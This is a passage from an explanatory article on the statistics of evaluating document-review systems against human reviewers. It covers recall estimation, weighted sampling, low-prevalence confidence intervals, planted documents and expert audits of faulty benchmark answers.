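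The researchers then divided the documents into eleven groups by which software had found them and how the barristers had coded them. They sampled 400 documents from each of ten groups and 1,600 from the documents neither product had found. An independent reviewer judged the sample blind. The table gives the estimated recall, with Harbison and colleagues' published figures for the same comparison in brackets.

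| Category | Software used first | Grossman and Cormack's software | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grossman and Cormack's | 81% (83%) | 65% (73%) |
| 3 | Grossman and Cormack's | 87% (89%) | 69% (88%) |
| 4 | Commercial | 56% (58%) | 54% (54%) |
| 5 | Grossman and Cormack's | 78% (77%) | 24% (25%) |
| 7 | Grossman and Cormack's | 59% (58%) | 42% (43%) |
| 9 | Grossman and Cormack's | 93% (94%) | 55% (59%) |

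Grossman and Cormack's software led in every category and, on average, each relevant document cost 44% as much to find. Most of the differences between the two papers' figures are small, but in category 3 the lead is 18 points in one paper and one point in the other. Neither paper explains why the figures differ.

The lawsuit settled before the researchers could finish, and they never measured recall for four of the five even-numbered categories, so the comparison lost most of its protection against order effects. In the one category where the barristers used the commercial software first, the two products performed almost equally well. Memory doesn't easily explain the larger gaps elsewhere, since it should have helped the commercial software, which they used second. But the barristers' idea of relevance could have changed between reviews, and one even-numbered category isn't enough to rule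 that out.

### Weighting documents from an uneven sample

The eleven groups were very different sizes. In category 9, the two reviews covered at most 9,100 documents between them, so at least 159,900 were in the group that neither product had found. Each of the 1,600 documents sampled from that group represented about 100 others, while each document sampled from the other groups represented an average of at most two or three. Counting all the sampled documents equally would leave most of the missed documents out of the estimate.

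The standard correction is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson that *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* cites. It divides each sampled document's value by the probability that the sample would include it:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the referee accepts document i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the document's chance of selection. An accepted document with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten when it is sampled. That happens in one sample in ten on average, so its average contribution is one. The estimated total is therefore unbiased, however unequal the chances are, provided that every document has some chance of selection and the evaluators know what it is.

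The next table applies this to the running example, comparing the human reviewer with the perfect system. The referee has the same error rates as the reviewer but makes mistakes independently.

| Who accepted the documents | Documents | Sampled | Each stands for | Referee accepts | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 700 | 100 | 7 | 70 | 490 |
| Only the system | 300 | 100 | 3 | 70 | 210 |
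| Only the reviewer | 990 | 99 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Neither | 98,010 | 990 | 99 | 10 | 990 |

An estimated 1,700 documents are relevant. The system found 700 of them (490 + 210), for a measured recall of 41%, while the reviewer found 500 (490 + 10), for 29%. Without the weights, recall would be 93% for the system and 47% for the reviewer.

Both weighted recall figures are far too low, because the referee's ten acceptances in the last group are all mistakes and count as 990 documents. But these mistakes lower both figures by the same proportion. If the referee had accepted five documents in that group instead of ten, the figures would be 58% and 41%, and the system would still have found 1.4 times as many relevant documents as the reviewer, close to the true ratio of 1.43.

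To find out which side has higher recall, evaluators therefore need to check only the documents that one side accepted and the other did not. In this example, the referee can do this by reading 199 documents. Evaluators need the documents that neither side accepted only to estimate absolute recall, which Harbison and colleagues say should not serve as a pass mark.

Grossman and colleagues used unequal sampling in the 2016 Total Recall test to compare systems fairly with independent judgments of only a sample of the documents. Weighting the sample doesn't correct mistakes in those judgments. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that, on average, it equals the count that would result from judging the whole collection the same way.

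### How few relevant documents a sample contains

A simple random sample of the whole collection needs no weights, but it contains few relevant documents when prevalence is low. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* notes that a sample of 1,000 documents will include only about 20 relevant ones if prevalence is 2%. The recall estimate depends only on those 20, so the other 980 don't make it more accurate.

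The article also corrects a common misunderstanding of the "385 documents" rule. To estimate a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence, a sample needs up to 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385 cases. When the percentage is recall, only relevant documents count as cases. The table shows what this means for a review whose measured recall is 80%.

| Prevalence | Relevant documents in a sample of 1,000 | 95% confidence interval for recall | Sample needed for 385 relevant documents |
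|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 74% to 85% | 1,925 |
| 10% | 100 | 71% to 87% | 3,850 |
| 2% | 20 | 56% to 94% | 19,250 |
| 1% | 10 | 44% to 97% | 38,500 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 28% to 99% | 77,000 |

Sampling only the unselected documents doesn't avoid the problem. The article gives the example of a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. A team selects 8,500 documents, samples 1,500 of the rest, and finds ten relevant ones among them. The estimated recall is 67%, with a confidence interval of 41% to 83%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 10,000 were exact. If that number came from a sample of 1,000 with 20 relevant documents, the true total could be from about 6,000 to 15,000.

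Finding no relevant documents in a sample of the discard pile also doesn't prove that recall is high. By the "rule of three", if none of *n* sampled documents is relevant, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/*n*. For a sample of 300, that limit is 1%, which is 980 documents in a discard pile of 98,010. A team that had found 1,000 relevant documents could therefore be confident only that its recall was above about 50%.

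Low prevalence weakens comparisons too. Suppose a random sample contains 20 relevant documents, and the system finds 16 while the reviewer finds 12, including ten that the system also found. The system then has six that the reviewer missed, and the reviewer has two that the system missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. With ten times as many relevant documents and the same percentages, the split would be 60 to 20, which would almost never happen by chance. Evaluators can get more evidence from the same amount of reading by sampling mainly from the documents on which the two disagree.

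### Evidence that doesn't depend on a fresh opinion

A referee's judgment is still an opinion about the same document, and the referee may share a misunderstanding with one or both sides. Evaluators can sometimes get another kind of evidence.

Evaluators can write documents whose relevance they know in advance, hide them in the collection and count how many the system and the human reviewers each find. This works even when relevant documents are rare, because the evaluators decide how many to plant. If a system finds 40 of 50 planted documents, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on documents of that kind is 66% to 90%. Planted documents that only look relevant, such as a joke about shredding, can test how often irrelevant documents are marked relevant.

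The invoice study came close to this, because some of its 50 invoices were synthetic. Whoever writes an invoice with an expense above a fixed cap knows that the charge breaks the rules. But Whitehouse and colleagues used the panel's consensus as the answer for these invoices too, instead of what the writer knew. The billing rules also covered matters such as excessive research, on which the writer's view is only another opinion. Planting works best where a rule leaves little room for interpretation, as with the coloured shapes that Xu and colleagues used to check their method.

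Planted documents are also limited by the writer's imagination. The lawyers in the STAIRS study missed documents that called an accident an "unfortunate situation". Somebody planting documents about an accident would probably use the word "accident", which would make measured recall too high. Software might also recognise planted documents by their style. Lawyers would have to remove every planted document before handing anything to the other side.

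In medical reviews, a screener who sees only a title and abstract is predicting whether the paper will meet the criteria, and reading the full paper tests that prediction. In the European search for research on new genetic techniques, for example, full-text review overturned most of the third reviewer's corrections to the AI's exclusions. People reading the full papers still have to interpret the criteria, but they have much more information than the screeners did.

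This evidence is fair only if reviewers read every paper that either the human screeners or the system selected. If they read only the screeners' selections, nobody can confirm the system's extra finds. Reviewers will still not see eligible studies that both rejected, but evaluators can estimate their number with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the screeners find 16 eligible studies and the system finds 17, with 14 in common. Together they have found 19, and the estimated total is 16 × 17 / 14, or about 19.4. The method assumes that the screeners and the system miss studies independently. If both overlook papers in foreign languages, many more eligible studies could exist without changing the estimate.

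Medical imaging offers a firmer check, because when a radiologist or a program marks a scan as suspicious, a biopsy can show whether the tissue is cancerous. A program can therefore prove more accurate than the radiologist. However, doctors seldom biopsy patients whose scans look normal, and this can again keep the program from scoring above the radiologist. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, and the radiologist detects 80 of them and the program 85, including 70 that both detect. If doctors biopsy only the patients the radiologist marked, they will not confirm the 15 cancers that only the program detected, and the program will get credit for 70 cancers while the radiologist gets credit for 80.

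| Who has a biopsy | Confirmed cancers | Radiologist's measured recall | Program's measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the radiologist marked | 80 | 100% | 88% |
| Patients either one marked | 95 | 84% | 89% |

The first policy makes the better reader look worse. The second ranks them correctly but still overstates how well both perform, because nobody examines the five patients whom both missed. Following patients for several years, as Parikh's team did for kidney injuries after heart surgery, reveals some of these cases. But a cancer that appears two years later may not have existed at the time of the scan, and pathologists also make mistakes.

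Lawsuits rarely provide an outcome of this kind. The Irish case settled, so no trial showed which documents mattered. Even a trial would have tested only the few documents lawyers chose to use.

### When experts' answers are wrong

Designers of AI benchmarks have the same problem with exam questions. Physics is a useful case because experts can often rederive the right answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six physics benchmarks. They sorted apparent failures into mistakes by the model, mistakes by the grading program, and faults in the question or reference answer. The table gives average accuracy before and after correction for five of the six benchmarks.

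| Benchmark | Questions before, after | GPT-5.6-Sol | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |

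Some of the errors were obvious. For example, PHYBench's grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On the three benchmarks drawn from published exercises, including PHYBench and UGPhysics, the auditors examined 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to the model.

Some corrected scores are less convincing than others. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. In an average attempt, GPT-5.6-Sol answered about 96 of the original 202 questions correctly, and about 91 of the 116 left after the researchers dropped 86. Its score rose because of the dropped questions, not because it received credit for more answers. Dropping faulty questions is right, but the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on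 every attempt in a separate run. Faulty questions on which its answers had been marked correct therefore stayed in, as happens when an adjudicator reviews conflicts in only one direction.

Choosing questions by one model's failures also favours that model over the others. The auditors chose questions this way for both PHYBench and UGPhysics. After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last to first on PHYBench and from second to first on UGPhysics. Better grading may explain part of the change on PHYBench, but the corrected rankings are not a fair comparison of the three models.

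CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, provides better evidence. The experts repaired 29 questions, dropped only one and kept the same grading method. GPT-5.6-Sol's average then rose from about 31 correct answers to 43. A repair could make a question easier, although Ansari and colleagues say they only corrected errors and added assumptions the answer depended on. Reviewers also saw models' responses during the audit, so a persuasive response could have influenced some decisions. This risk is less worrying in physics than in document review, because a physicist can check a derivation step by step.

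The auditors of CritPt, a set of research-level problems, had no access to the official answers and derived their own. Graded against those answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 problems in their original wording, while an independent testing firm had reported 32.3% for all 70. The 14 unaudited problems can't explain the gap, because the model would have scored 66% overall even if it had failed all of them.

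Other audits have treated doubtful answers more cautiously. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), they sorted the questions into verified, revised and uncertain groups, which lets other researchers see how much a score depends on the uncertain ones. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* also mentions an audit of tests in which systems translate ordinary questions into database queries. Correcting the questions and reference queries in those tests could change the ranking of methods.

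### Choosing a reference

A single authority, an adjudicator, a panel or outside evidence can provide the reference for comparing a system with a human reviewer. The table compares the four in that role.

| Reference | Question it answers | Main bias | Cost | Can it show that the system is better than the human reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single authority | Who comes closer to what this person wants? | Favours the side that the authority briefed or trained; includes the authority's own slips | One judgment per sampled document, but from somebody with little time | Yes, if the reviewer is somebody else. It can't show that the system is better than the authority unless the authority judges again, blind |
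| Adjudication | Who is right where the two sides disagree? | Leaves shared mistakes in place; reasons or knowledge of who decided what can sway the adjudicator | Low, since the adjudicator reads mainly disputed documents | Yes, if a blind and independent adjudicator rules on conflicts in both directions |
| Consensus | Who comes closer to what most assessors would decide? | Repeats misunderstandings that the panel shares; omits relevant documents that are easy to miss | Several judgments per document | Yes, for an individual reviewer outside the panel, but not for the panel as a whole |
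| Outside evidence | Whose predictions came true? | Covers only cases that somebody could plant or follow up | Low for planted documents, high for years of follow-up | Yes, even for experts, but only for the kinds of case it covers |
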